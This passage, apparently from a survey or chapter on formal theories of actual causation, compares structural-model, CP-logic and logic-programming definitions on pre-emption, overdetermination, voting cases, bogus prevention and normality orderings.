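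To justify the definition, they connect it to the but-for test. They replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing. If another action then becomes the primary cause, they replace that too, and continue until no primary cause is left. In the reactor example, one replacement is enough, because without the cooling system's failure the core would have reached only 685 degrees by second 26. But if nobody had repaired the pipe and the story had gone on longer, the rupture alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees at second 35, so they would have to replace the rupture as well. When change is continuous, a pre-empted backup can therefore begin before the cause that pre-empts it.

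Khan and colleagues prove that if none of the contexts was active at the start, then after all the replacements either the effect is gone or the remaining sequence of actions is impossible. They do not regard this as proof that the definition is correct, because a definition that always identified the last action as the cause would pass the same test. In the reactor example, the last action is the repair of the pipe.

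## Pre-emption and overdetermination: where the verdicts part

Pre-emption and overdetermination remain the two standard tests for any account of actual causation. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which uses the modified definition, takes them as the two basic patterns for its synthetic tests. The table compares five definitions on the three stories from the first section. The coffee story appears twice because it has a second version, in which Assassin holds back and Backup poisons the coffee instead.

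| Is this a cause of the outcome? | Updated | Modified | CP-logic (2011) | Bochman | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle: Suzy's throw | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bottle: Billy's throw | no | no | no | no | no |
| Coffee: Assassin's poisoning | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Coffee, second version: Assassin's holding back | no | no | no | yes | yes, if deliberate |
| Disjunctive fire: the match | yes | part of a cause | yes, with an extra law | yes | yes |

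Several entries depend on the choice of model. The Halpern–Pearl verdicts on the bottle hold only if the model includes the variables for the two hits, and the verdicts on the coffee are for the plain equations *B* = ¬*A* and *D* = *A* ∨ *B*. The entries in the CP-logic column are for a model in which Backup is certain to act. If Backup might fail, Assassin's poisoning is a cause under the 2012 version.

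Gelfond and colleagues do not discuss the coffee story, but their definition can be applied to it. If the poisoning is the only deliberate action in the scenario, every proof of the death starts from it, so the poisoning is the deliberate cause. Now suppose the scenario also lists Victim's drinking as a deliberate action at a later step. Without the drinking there would be no death, so the moment of the poisoning is no longer a candidate inflection point, and Victim's drinking becomes the only deliberate cause. The same rule excluded Suzy's aiming, but the result is much harder to accept here.

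### Who was first: the model or the story?

All five definitions agree that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but they represent the order of arrival differently. Halpern and Pearl's model encodes it in the equation for Billy's hit, *BH* = *BT* ∧ ¬*SH*. Vennekens objects that this treats a contingent detail of one story like the general fact that rocks break bottles. One has to rewrite the equations to ask whether Suzy's throw would still have been the cause if Billy's rock had arrived first, although this should be a question about another story in the same domain.

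Gelfond and colleagues make the same complaint, appealing to elaboration tolerance, and add a second variation in which Suzy's rock arrives first but is too weak to break the bottle. They list both Bochman and Vennekens among the authors who treat the order as background knowledge. This is fair to Bochman's short model of the bottle, where the rule for Billy applies only if Suzy does not throw, but it seems unfair to Vennekens. His laws for the two throws do not mention the order, and his definition takes it from the branch.

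Halpern replied in 2015 that a modeller can leave the order to the context or index the variables by time. He gives no equations for the first option, but they are easy to supply. Let *F* be an exogenous variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock is the first to arrive when both children throw, and 0 if Billy's is:

- *SH* = *ST* ∧ (*F* ∨ ¬*BT*)
- *BH* = *BT* ∧ (¬*F* ∨ ¬*ST*)
- *BS* = *SH* ∨ *BH*

If *F* is 1 and both throw, Suzy's rock hits and Billy's does not. If we hold *BH* at 0 and remove her throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is the cause under the modified definition. If *F* is 0, the same argument shows that Billy's throw is the cause. The equations are the same in both cases, so Vennekens's question now concerns two contexts of one model.

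These equations allow for only one kind of variation, however. A weak throw, a third child or a simultaneous arrival would each require new ones. Indexing by time does better. Let *ST* and *BT* now record the moment at which each child's rock arrives, with 0 for no throw. For every moment *t*:

- *H*ₜ = (*ST* = *t* ∨ *BT* = *t*) ∧ ¬*BS*ₜ₋₁
- *BS*ₜ = *BS*ₜ₋₁ ∨ *H*ₜ

A context with *ST* = 1 and *BT* = 2 gives the usual story, in which Suzy is first. Swapping the values makes Billy first, and setting both to 1 makes the rocks arrive together. The first equation has the same content as the mechanism for throws in W, namely that an arriving rock breaks the bottle if the bottle is still whole.

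Halpern's reply therefore succeeds in defending structural models, because they can keep the order of events out of the general laws. But he concedes that the critics are right about the usual model of the bottle, in which the equation for Billy's hit is a shortcut that fits one story. The shortcut is harmless for reaching a verdict about one bottle, but it is a poor choice for a law about rocks that is meant to be reused. Gelfond and colleagues have such reuse in mind when they suggest keeping these laws in a library.

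Even with the better equations, a context still has to give exact values, while a scenario in W need only specify that Suzy's rock arrived first. A user of structural models can check every context that fits this description, much as W checks every interpretation, but the Halpern–Pearl definitions do not include that step.

Even with the order moved into the context, the model still needs the variables for the hits. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that "preemption requires proof": an apparent cause should count as a cause unless the model contains evidence that it was blocked, and this evidence must come from a variable that is not a cause of the outcome. In the bottle story, *BH* = 0 is the evidence that Billy's throw was blocked. Dyrkolbotn thinks this explains the verdict better than the modified definition does. To show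 that Suzy's throw was a cause, that definition relies on a situation in which Billy throws, Suzy does not, and Billy's rock still fails to hit, which the model's equations rule out.

### When either source is enough

Nothing blocks the lightning or the match in the disjunctive fire, so both should count as causes by Dyrkolbotn's standard. Most of the definitions agree. The updated definition counts the lightning as a cause by supposing that there was no match. In Bochman's calculus, the active rules *L* ⇒ *FF* and *MD* ⇒ *FF* each yield the fire from a different source, and the fire does not follow without a premise. Gelfond and colleagues treat the parallel case of two rocks that reach the bottle at the same step. Each rock has its own causal chain, and neither chain contains the other, so each throw is a cause even if one child threw earlier. Beckers also considers it intuitive that each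 of two such events is a cause by itself.

When either the lightning or the match would have been enough to start the fire, only their conjunction is a cause under the modified definition, whereas each is a cause under the older definitions. Halpern sees merit in both answers. Counting each source as a cause is arguably an advantage of the older definitions, but they give the same answer for a fire that needed both sources. The modified definition distinguishes the two fires, because it counts the lightning and the match as two separate causes only when the fire needed both.

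The difference between a cause and a part of one depends on how much detail the model includes. Halpern credits an anonymous reviewer with an example in which three variables describe how the fire came about:

- *OL* = *L* ∧ ¬*MD* (only the lightning)
- *OM* = ¬*L* ∧ *MD* (only the match)
- *LM* = *L* ∧ *MD* (both)
- *FF* = *OL* ∨ *OM* ∨ *LM*

In the actual case, *LM* is 1 and the other two are 0. If we freeze *OM* at 0 and remove the lightning, *LM* becomes 0, *OL* stays at 0, and there is no fire. The lightning is now a cause by itself, and so is the match, by the symmetric argument. Halpern considers this result desirable. A modeller who includes these variables evidently cares how the fire started, and without the lightning it would have started differently. If two sources make a fiercer fire, the variables could also stand for its intensity.

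Halpern's defence is less convincing for a one-sided version. A modeller who cares only whether lightning was a cause might add only *OM*, with *FF* = *L* ∨ *OM*. Freezing *OM* at 0 again makes the lightning a cause, but the match is no longer even part of a cause on any of the three definitions. Halpern calls this a feature too, because the model reflects an interest only in the lightning. But the equations are the same as in the bottle story, with the lightning in place of Suzy's hit and *OM* in place of Billy's, so they equally describe a fire in which the lightning came first and the match fell on burning ground. If an arsonist's match helped to start the fire, it should count as a cause even if the investigator was interested only in the lightning.

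CP-logic also needs an addition, because only one of its laws can take effect at a time. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* adds the joint law *fire* ← *lightning* ∧ *match* to the two single-source laws. The lightning and the match then each count as a cause if the joint law starts the fire.

The joint law, like *LM* in Halpern's richer model, represents the two sources acting together, so a test can show that each was needed for that joint process. Even with this law, if we know only that there was lightning, a match and a fire, some branches have a single law firing first, so each source is a possible cause but not a certain one.

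If "part of a cause" means what others call a cause, the modified definition agrees with its rivals about the fire. The disagreement is about more than words when the contributions are unequal. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and a second dumps 60, and the fish die. Who caused their death depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

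| Kilograms needed to kill the fish | Causes on the updated definition | Causes on the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | each company | each company |
| 80 | the larger polluter, and also the smaller if the larger could have dumped, say, 50 | the larger polluter only |
| 50 | each company | the two companies together |

In the middle row, the smaller polluter is not part of a cause on the modified definition, because the fish would have survived if the larger polluter alone had dumped nothing. Halpern is not sure what the right answer is. In law, the smaller polluter would usually count as a contributing cause, but on the updated definition, whether it is a cause depends on the amounts the other company might have dumped. Halpern suggests handling the case with a separate measure of blame that accounts for what each company knew about the quantities.

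Dyrkolbotn presses the point with a poisoning of the same form. One full dose kills. Jane gives Bob half a dose and Julie gives him a whole one, and either could have given any other amount. On the modified definition Julie's dose is the only cause of Bob's death. Two small changes bring Jane back:

- If Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, Bob would have died whatever she did, given Jane's half. Both women would have had to act differently to save him, so Jane's dose is part of a cause.
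- If Mary and Mia replace Julie and each gives 99 per cent of a dose, Bob survives if Jane and Mary both hold back, though not if only one of the three does. Jane's dose is again part of a cause, although her share of the poison has fallen from a third to about a fifth.

Dyrkolbotn blames AC3, the requirement that a cause contain no superfluous conjuncts. In the original case, Jane and Julie together fail AC3 because Julie's dose is enough by itself. This shows that Julie made a larger difference, but that is no reason to think her poison stopped Jane's from working. This is a good objection. If the larger dose did neutralise the smaller, a modeller could add a variable for that.

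### Seventeen votes to two

Dyrkolbotn's principle gives a less attractive verdict in Livengood's election. That verdict depends on which groups of voters are causes on the modified definition. The winner beats the only other candidate 17–2. If seven supporters switch sides, the winner still leads 10–9, but an eighth switch makes the count 9–10. Any eight of the seventeen supporters therefore form a cause, and each supporter's vote is part of one. A group of ten, the size given in Halpern's 2015 paper, fails AC3 because it includes eight supporters who could have reversed the result by themselves. The number may come from ten being a majority of nineteen.

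Under the updated definition, each of the seventeen votes is a cause by itself, because it would have decided the election if seven other supporters had switched.

Adding a third candidate, who gets no votes, gives the winner's supporters another way to defect. The table lists the votes for the winner, the runner-up and the third candidate, in that order.

| Winner's supporters who switch | All to the runner-up | All to the third candidate |
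|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10–9–0 | 10–2–7 |
| 8 | 9–10–0 | 9–2–8 |
| 9 | 8–11–0 | 8–2–9 |

Eight voters are still enough to change the outcome if they all switch to the runner-up. Seven are not enough, even if they and the runner-up's two supporters all switch to the third candidate, because the count is then 10–0–9. Under the modified definition, the causes are therefore the same groups of eight as before. The updated definition also counts the runner-up's two supporters as causes, under the contingency 9–2–8.

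The NESS test divides the voters in the same way as the modified definition. Any ten votes for the winner guarantee victory whatever the other nine voters do, and each of the seventeen votes for the winner is a necessary member of some set of ten. A set with fewer than ten votes for the winner does not guarantee victory, because all the remaining voters could back the runner-up. Adding the runner-up's actual votes does not make such a set sufficient, so those votes are never necessary members of a sufficient set. The result is the same whether or not a third candidate stands.

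In Dyrkolbotn's voting examples, someone who voted for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania, which Trump carried, contributed to his becoming president, because the vote would have been decisive if Trump had had less support there. Someone who voted for him in New York, which he lost, did not contribute, because that vote would be decisive only if people who opposed him had voted differently. In general, Dyrkolbotn lets one change only facts that already count as causes, and hold others at their actual values.

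In the three-candidate election, this rule allows the verdict that Livengood's example was meant to discredit, that a vote for the runner-up was a cause of the winner's victory. The winner's seventeen supporters already count as causes, so we may suppose that eight of them had voted for the third candidate. The vote of a runner-up's supporter would then be decisive. Nobody outside the seventeen has voted differently, so there is no evidence of blocking, and the rule requires us to count that supporter as a cause. Requiring proof of blocking makes sense when two doses of poison are both in Bob's body. But a vote for the runner-up did not contribute to the winner's victory, so there was nothing to block.

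### The assassin who holds back

In the second version of the coffee story, Assassin does not poison the coffee, so Backup does, and Victim dies (*A* = 0, *B* = 1, *D* = 1). Backup's poisoning passes even the but-for test. The definitions differ on whether Assassin's inaction was also a cause.

In *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting*, Bochman counts Assassin's holding back as a cause of Victim's death. The active rules are ¬*A* ⇒ *B* and *B* ⇒ *D*, and Cut turns them into ¬*A* ⇒ *D*. Holding back is a cause because *D* does not follow from the active rules without a premise. If all the rules were available, one could combine ¬*A* ⇒ *D* with *A* ⇒ *D* by Or and conclude that Victim dies in any case. Bochman accepts this as a general claim, but *A* ⇒ *D* is not active when Assassin does nothing.

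On the modified definition, holding back is a cause only if Victim survives when we set *A* to 1, perhaps with *B* frozen. If *B* is free, it becomes 0 and Assassin's poison kills Victim. If *B* is frozen at 1, the cup contains two poisons. Victim dies either way, so holding back is not a cause. No contingency allowed by the updated definition changes this, because *D* = *A* ∨ *B* makes *D* equal to 1 whenever *A* is 1.

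Under CP-logic, the omission is also not a cause of the death. To test an omission, one adds a law that makes the missing event happen. The law by which Assassin's poison kills had become impossible before the death, so the definition keeps it, and in the test Victim dies of that poison instead.

In W, the answer depends on how the scenario describes Assassin's inaction. Suppose a mechanism makes Backup act if Assassin has not acted at the agreed time. If the scenario lists a deliberate refusal, a proof of the death can start from that refusal, which is then a cause. If Assassin merely failed to turn up, it holds by default in W that no poisoning took place, and Backup still acts. The proof then contains no deliberate action, so the death has no deliberate cause.

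Bochman finds the modified definition's answer surprising, and finds it more surprising still that the answer changes when one adds an event between Assassin's poisoning and the death. Let *P* be 1 if Victim drinks coffee containing Assassin's poison:

- *P* = *A*
- *B* = ¬*A*
- *D* = *P* ∨ *B*

If we hold *P* at its actual value of 0 and set *A* to 1, Backup stands down, none of Assassin's poison reaches Victim, and *D* is 0. Assassin's holding back is now a cause under the modified definition, and under the updated one with the same witness. Bochman shares Hitchcock's worry about verdicts that depend on finding an intermediate event that the story does not bring to our attention.

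An intermediate event does not always have this effect. Suppose Backup watches the cup instead of Assassin, so that *B* = ¬*P*. If we freeze *P* at 0 and let Assassin act, Backup finds no poison in the coffee and adds some, and Victim dies. The answer is again no. The modified definition's answer therefore depends on what Backup was watching.

A defender could say that this difference is real, because if Backup watches Assassin, Assassin would have saved Victim's life by using a poison that failed. But nothing in the story suggests that the poison would have failed. The coffee contained no poison only because Assassin had not put any there, and holding that fact fixed while letting Assassin act makes the poison fail without explanation. Halpern could exclude this witness as abnormal, as he does in other cases where an event happens without its usual result.

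Bochman's answer is the same in all three models, but it has a drawback. It counts Assassin's holding back as a cause of the death, even though poisoning would also have been a cause. Beckers and Vennekens have proposed a principle of asymmetry that forbids this. It says that if an event caused an outcome, the event's absence should not also have caused that outcome when only the event and its consequences are changed. Dyrkolbotn doubts that the principle holds in general. Suppose Bob has received half a lethal dose of each of two poisons, and a third person chooses which one to top up. That person causes Bob's death whichever poison they choose.

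The example shows that asymmetry has exceptions, but the third person gives Bob poison in either case, whereas Assassin's restraint only allowed Backup to act. It is more natural to say that holding back caused Backup to poison the coffee, and so caused Victim to die by Backup's hand instead of Assassin's. The but-for test already supports both claims, since neither effect would have occurred if Assassin had acted. Victim would have died whatever Assassin chose, so the modified definition's original "no" seems the better answer about the death itself.

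## Do equations carry enough information?

Suppose Assassin puts no poison in the coffee and there is no Backup. Bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised any poison, and Victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people deny that the antidote saved Victim's life. Hitchcock adapted this story, known in the literature as bogus prevention, from the philosopher Hiddleston.

Let *N* be 1 if there is no poison in the coffee, *G* be 1 if Bodyguard gives the antidote, and *S* be 1 if Victim survives. Victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so

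*S* = *N* ∨ *G*

This example has the same equation as the disjunctive fire, *FF* = *L* ∨ *MD*, with the variables renamed, and every variable has the value 1 in both stories. A definition that uses only equations and values must therefore treat the antidote and the match the same way. But people judge that the match is a cause and the antidote is not. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) call this the problem of isomorphism in *Graded Causation and Defaults*.

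Hall objected that the updated definition counts the antidote as a cause of Victim's survival, because it allows the contingency in which there was poison. The original definition does too. The modified definition does not allow that contingency, so the cause is the conjunction *N* = 1 ∧ *G* = 1, and the antidote is only part of it. Halpern counts this as an improvement, and thinks it not unreasonable to call the antidote part of a cause, since Victim would have died if there had been poison and no antidote. But the modified definition also makes the match only part of a cause of the fire, so it still does not distinguish the two stories. If people ordinarily use "cause" for what the definition calls part of a cause, as Halpern suggests when he discusses the fire, the antidote should be a cause too.

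Measuring the size of a contribution doesn't distinguish the match from the antidote either. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes the degree of responsibility he devised with Chockler. It is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends directly on the candidate cause. In an 11–0 election, five voters must switch before any remaining vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. The match and the antidote each need one change, so both have degree 1/2.

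### Ranking worlds by normality

Halpern added normality to the framework in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, and he and Hitchcock then developed the idea. They add an ordering ⪰ of worlds to the causal model, where *s* ⪰ *t* means that *s* is at least as normal as *t*. A world is any assignment of values to the endogenous variables, even one that breaks the equations. The ordering is reflexive and transitive, but it may leave two worlds incomparable. The equations still determine which counterfactuals are true, and the ordering does not affect this.

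Each witness (*W*, *w*, *x*′) describes the world that results from setting *X* to *x*′ and *W* to *w*. The new condition allows a witness only if that world is at least as normal as the actual one. Halpern and Hitchcock take the idea from the psychologists Kahneman and Miller, who observed that when people imagine an event turning out differently, they change what was exceptional about it rather than what was routine.

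One world is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none has a less typical value. In the fire example, the witness is a world with no lightning, no match and no fire. Lightning strikes and dropped matches are both unusual, so this world is more normal than the actual one, and the match remains a cause. In the antidote example, the witness is a world with poison and no antidote. It is more typical than the actual world in one respect and less typical in the other, so the two are incomparable. The condition therefore excludes the witness, and the antidote is no longer a cause. The assassin's restraint has the same witness, so it is no longer a cause either, a result Halpern and Hitchcock do not find especially counterintuitive. The condition applies unchanged to the modified definition.

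Allowing incomparable worlds matters here. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock had given each world a number, with 0 for the most normal. Coffee with neither poison nor antidote has rank 0, coffee with one of them has rank 1, and coffee with both has rank 2. They say that this ranking excludes the antidote as a cause. But the actual world (antidote only) and the witness (poison only) both have rank 1, and the condition allows ties, so the antidote is not excluded. Excluding it would require ranking a needless antidote as more normal than poison without an antidote, an ordering they later called not so natural.

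A deeper difficulty is that the verdict now depends on how common poisoning is. Halpern asks whether we would feel differently in a world where poisoning coffee was common or accepted. In such a world, the witness would be more normal than the actual situation, so the antidote would count as a cause of survival even though the cup contained no poison. That seems wrong, because widespread poisoning would make Bodyguard's precaution sensible, but the antidote would still have no effect in an unpoisoned cup.

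The condition is also hard to combine with the modified definition. To show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, that definition relies on a witness world in which she does not throw, Billy does, and his accurate rock fails to hit. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that variables typically obey their equations, and this world violates one. Unless the modeller treats a rock's not hitting the bottle as normal in itself, the ordering excludes the witness and Suzy's throw is no longer a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock make a similar choice in the coffee story, where Backup does nothing in the witness world although Assassin has not acted. They rank that world above the actual one because poisoning is wrong and unusual, and they give that more weight than the violated equation.

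### Better and worse causes

The ordering can also grade causes. A witness for a cause is a *best witness* if no other witness for that cause is more normal. One cause is better than another if its best witness is more normal. Halpern and Hitchcock expect people who are asked for "the" cause to name the best one.

An experiment by Knobe and Fraser illustrates this. A receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, although both do. A professor and an assistant each take one, leaving the receptionist without a pen for an important message. The problem depends equally on both acts. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment, subjects rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each person had caused the problem.

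| Who may take pens | Professor caused it | Assistant caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants only | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Both groups | 3.00 | 3.53 |

The assistant does the same permitted thing in both versions, yet the assistant's rating is a point higher when the professor breaks no rule. This is expected if people compare candidates. A world in which the professor doesn't take a pen is more normal than one in which the assistant doesn't, but only when the rule forbids professors to take pens.

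Courts make similar comparisons. Anne negligently spills petrol, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne as a cause of the resulting fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he acted from malice. Halpern and Hitchcock rank carelessness as more typical than negligence, and negligence as more typical than malice. This ranking makes Anne's negligence the better cause when Bob is careless, and Bob's act the better cause when he is malicious. Unlike the law, their account still counts Anne's negligence as a cause when Bob is malicious.

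Normality orderings can also represent disagreements between people who accept the same equation. A homeowner goes away in hot weather, a neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. Philosophers have held that such omissions are never causes, that they always are, that they are causes of a secondary kind, and that it depends on whether the neighbour ought to have watered. Each view corresponds to an ordering. If watering is less normal than doing nothing, the neighbour's omission has no admissible witness and so is not a cause. If watering is as normal as doing nothing but cool weather is more normal still, the omission is a cause but the heat is a better one. A promise to water makes watering the normal thing to do. Because the account can accommodate all four views, it does not determine which is correct, and Halpern and Hitchcock do not claim that it does.

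Mill, Lewis and Hall would object to building normality into causation. A lit match starts a fire only if there is oxygen, and on their view the oxygen is just as much a cause, even if nobody would mention it. Under the normality condition, oxygen is a cause only where it is normally absent, as in some laboratory chambers. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already treat match and oxygen equally. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) calls the causal model "the objective core of causation", to which judgements of normality add a subjective element. Beckers and Vennekens note that a single ordering covers both statistical and moral normality, which Halpern and Hitchcock separate only informally.

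### Adding the mechanism

Halpern and Hitchcock also offer a remedy without normality. An antidote keeps someone alive by neutralising poison, so one can add a variable *PN* for whether that reaction takes place:

- *PN* = ¬*N* ∧ *G*
- *S* = *N* ∨ *PN*

These equations have the same form as those for the two hits in the bottle story, with *PN* in place of Billy's hit. No poison was neutralised, so *PN* is 0, and the antidote is not a cause for the same reason that Billy's throw is not. The antidote is not even part of a cause on the modified definition, because the absence of poison is now a cause by itself. Halpern calls this "arguably a better solution" than normality, and its answer does not depend on how often people poison coffee.

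He applies the method to several other counterexamples. In one by the philosopher Brad Weslake, three switches *A*, *B* and *C* each have the positions −1, 0 and 1, and a lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. In the actual case, *A* is at 1 and the other two are at −1. *B* and *C* turned the lamp on, and *A* seems irrelevant. On the updated definition, however, *A* = 1 is a cause, because if *B* had been at 1, the lamp would be on with *A* at 1 but off with *A* at 0, since all three positions would then differ.

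Halpern tells a second story with the same equation, in which the lamp is on if at least one position is empty. With three switches and three positions, some position is empty exactly when two switches agree, so the lamp responds to every setting as it did in the first story. But now *A* = 1 does seem to matter, because it helps keep position 0 empty. Had *A* been at 0, the lamp would still have been on, but because no switch was at 1.

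Adding variables distinguishes the stories. For the first story, let *TWO*(*i*) be 1 if at least two switches are at *i*. For the second, let *NOT*(*i*) be 1 if no switch is at *i*. In each story, the lamp is on if any of its three new variables is 1.

| Model of the lamp | Is *A* = 1 a cause on the updated definition? | On the modified definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Switches and lamp only | yes | no |
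| With *TWO*(−1), *TWO*(0), *TWO*(1) | no | no |
| With *NOT*(−1), *NOT*(0), *NOT*(1) | yes | yes |

In the last row, the modified test freezes *NOT*(−1) and *NOT*(1) at 0 and changes *A* to 0. Position 0 is then no longer empty, and the lamp goes out. The modified definition gets Weslake's story right without the extra variables but needs them for the other story. Halpern explains that the definition requires some variable whose actual value shows the causal process at work.

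Glymour and colleagues give a harder case, in which five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay at the campfire. If the first two voters agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first differs, the first voter's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so the group goes on the round-up.

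Only the first vote is a but-for cause. If the second voter had chosen the campfire, the first would still have won, alone against four. Under the updated definition, all five votes are causes, including the three against. The third vote, for example, matters in the case where the second voter chooses the campfire. The first voter then wins only because the other four agree, and the third voter is one of those four.

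Halpern says that only the first vote is a cause under the modified definition. This is true of single votes, but the second vote and any one of the campfire votes together also form a cause. For example, if the second and third voters both switch, the campfire wins three to two, but neither switch alone changes the result. So the three opponents of the round-up are still parts of causes.

Halpern adds a variable for each of the three rules, recording whether it applies and what it recommends. One can then change the second vote while holding fixed that the second rule did not apply. The decision passes to the majority, which now favors the campfire.

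| Vote | Updated, votes only | Modified, votes only | Both, with a variable for each rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, for the round-up | cause | cause | cause |
| Second, for the round-up | cause | part of a cause | cause |
| Each of the three for the campfire | cause | part of a cause | neither |

The last column matches Halpern's own intuition. But he also rewrites the voting procedure as two different rules that give the same result for every possible vote. With variables for those rules, all five votes are causes on the updated definition, a result he finds not so unreasonable. It is hard to agree, because two ranches could adopt the two wordings, hold identical votes and always reach identical decisions. A vote to stay at the campfire would then be a cause of the round-up on one ranch but not on the other.

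Halpern answers that a new variable is more than an abbreviation, because adding it commits the modeller to the possibility of intervening on it. In a circuit, such an intervention might correspond to a faulty connection. The two lamps would then respond differently to tampering, and one could tell which was which by opening them up. But Halpern also allows variables that have no physical counterpart and only help someone structure the story. Nothing outside the story can show that those variables are the right ones.

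### Laws, defaults and the order of events

CP-logic has the missing information built in, because its atoms are false by default and its branches record the order of events. Vennekens gives the antidote story four laws, one of them for death and none for survival. The asterisks stand for unknown probabilities that do not affect the result:

- (*antidote* : ∗)
- (*change_of_heart* : ∗)
- *poison* ← ¬*change_of_heart*
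- *death* ← *poison* ∧ ¬*antidote*

Survival "occurs" when death becomes impossible. In the story, Assassin has a change of heart first, which rules out both poison and death. The law for the antidote has not fired at that point, so the test discards it, and preventing the antidote changes nothing. The change of heart is a cause, because without it there would have been poison and no antidote.

The order of events affects this reasoning, as the table shows.

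| Order of events | Is the antidote a cause of survival? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Change of heart, then antidote | no | Victim was already safe |
| Antidote, then change of heart | no | the law for poison could still fire, so the test discards it |
| Poison, then antidote | yes | the poison would have killed Victim |
| Antidote, then poison | no | as in the second row |

Vennekens says that the antidote would be a cause if Bodyguard gave it after Assassin had failed to have a change of heart. Read literally, the definition also requires the poison to be in the cup by then, because otherwise the poison's law is among those discarded. This makes the last row a serious problem. If Bodyguard treats the coffee and Assassin poisons it a minute later, the antidote saves Victim's life but does not count as a cause under the definition. The same would hold for a vaccine given before exposure to a disease.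 The rule that nobody can cause what is already the case works well for a broken bottle, but survival is not permanent in the same way. Victim is safe after the antidote only because the antidote will counteract poison that arrives later.

Under Bochman's definition, the answer depends on which clausal, non-redundant rules the modeller writes. If the rules are "no poison causes survival" and "antidote causes survival", both are active and the antidote is a cause, like the match. If the second rule is instead "poison and antidote together cause survival", it is inactive and the antidote is not a cause. The modeller has a good reason to prefer this conditional rule, because it is a general truth about antidotes. The corresponding rule for Billy, "his throw breaks the bottle if Suzy does not throw", was suspect because it held only in one story.

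Cabalar and Fandinno's algebra needs no such choice if the program has one rule for death, with the conditions *poison* and not *antidote*. Nothing derives the poison, so the value of *death* is 0 and does not include the antidote. If there had been poison, the antidote would have appeared as an inhibitor of the death. The definition in the language W covers only causes of changes, and Victim's staying alive is not a change. This rules out the needless antidote as a cause, but it would also rule out an antidote that counteracted real poison, unless the model included another change for it to cause, such as the poison becoming harmless.

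Of the other structural-model definitions, Beckers's must count the antidote as a cause, because they use only the equations and values and count each source of the disjunctive fire as a cause. Hall's definition and Andreas and Günther's 2025 version avoid this by using defaults. So every account that separates the antidote from the match uses something beyond the equation and its values.

### Can the modeller choose the answer?

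All these remedies face the same objection, which Halpern and Hitchcock raise against their own. A modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every possible witness. Modellers also choose whether to add a mechanism variable, how to order events and whether to put an extra condition in a rule. If they make these choices to fit what they have already decided the cause was, the definition only restates their opinion.

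Halpern's general reply is the one he and Pearl gave earlier, that arguing about models is the right argument to have. This only helps if one can criticise a model without first deciding what caused what. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* lists several faults that one can detect in this way:

- **Missing values.** Soldiers obey the highest-ranking officer who gives an order, and a sergeant and a major both order them to march. If "march" and "no order" are the only values, the model cannot express what happens when the orders conflict.
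- **Logically related variables.** One variable for "Martha says hello" and another for "Martha says hello loudly" would allow the meaningless intervention in which she says it loudly without saying it.
- **Values that do not exclude each other.** A single variable for whose rock hits the bottle, Suzy's or Billy's, cannot represent both hitting or neither.
- **Confused times.** A careless camper will go camping in June, and start a forest fire, unless there is a fire in May. With one variable for "there is a fire", the equations contradict each other. With one variable for each month, they have a solution and predict correctly that only a fire in May would keep the camper at home.

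In each case the faulty model misdescribes what could happen or what an intervention would do. *PN* is slightly suspect on the second count too, because nobody can neutralise poison that is not there. This does not change the verdict on the antidote, because no witness requires *PN* to be 1.

Halpern and Hitchcock propose similar checks for normality. Statistics, moral rules, institutional policies and standards of proper functioning all exist before anyone asks about a particular cause. If a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, a court can look up whether it met the legal standard. If it did not, the belt may be a cause of the death; otherwise the court will blame the force of the crash. But the sources of norms can conflict. Livengood raised the case of a homeowner who asks a neighbour known to be unreliable to water the flowers. Watering them is normal by the moral standard but not by the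 statistical one. Halpern and Hitchcock offer only a hunch that people would shift some of the blame to the homeowner for trusting such a person.

One can also check whether a verdict stays the same when the model becomes more detailed. Halpern considers *conservative extensions*, which add variables without changing how the old ones respond to each other. Even these can reverse a verdict. Take two unrelated facts, *A* = 1 and *B* = 1, and add a variable *X* that is actually 1, such that *B* would be 0 if *A* and *X* were both 0. On the updated definition, *A* = 1 is now a cause of *B* = 1, under the contingency *X* = 0. Adding another variable can make *A* = 1 no longer a cause, adding a third can make it a cause again, and so on without end.

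Taking normality into account stops the alternation. Halpern proves that if it is abnormal for the new variables to depart from their equations, a single fact that is not a cause cannot become one through a conservative extension. He admits that this assumption is strong but thinks it is reasonable in practice, because people usually leave a variable out when it has the value they expect. A lawyer could use this result to challenge a causal claim, since if adding a relevant detail defeats the claim, adding further details of this kind will not restore it.

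The philosophers Blanchard and Schaffer have argued that well-chosen variables make normality unnecessary. Halpern disagrees, partly because no theorem shows that extra variables can always replace it. He also cites Livengood's example of Jack and Jill, who both stay at home in an election that the Republicans win easily. Jack would have voted Republican and Jill Democrat. With enough other votes changed, a Democratic vote by either would have been decisive, so a model without normality counts both abstentions as causes of the Republican victory. A Democratic vote would have been quite abnormal for Jack but not for Jill, so adding normality to the model leaves only her abstention as a cause.

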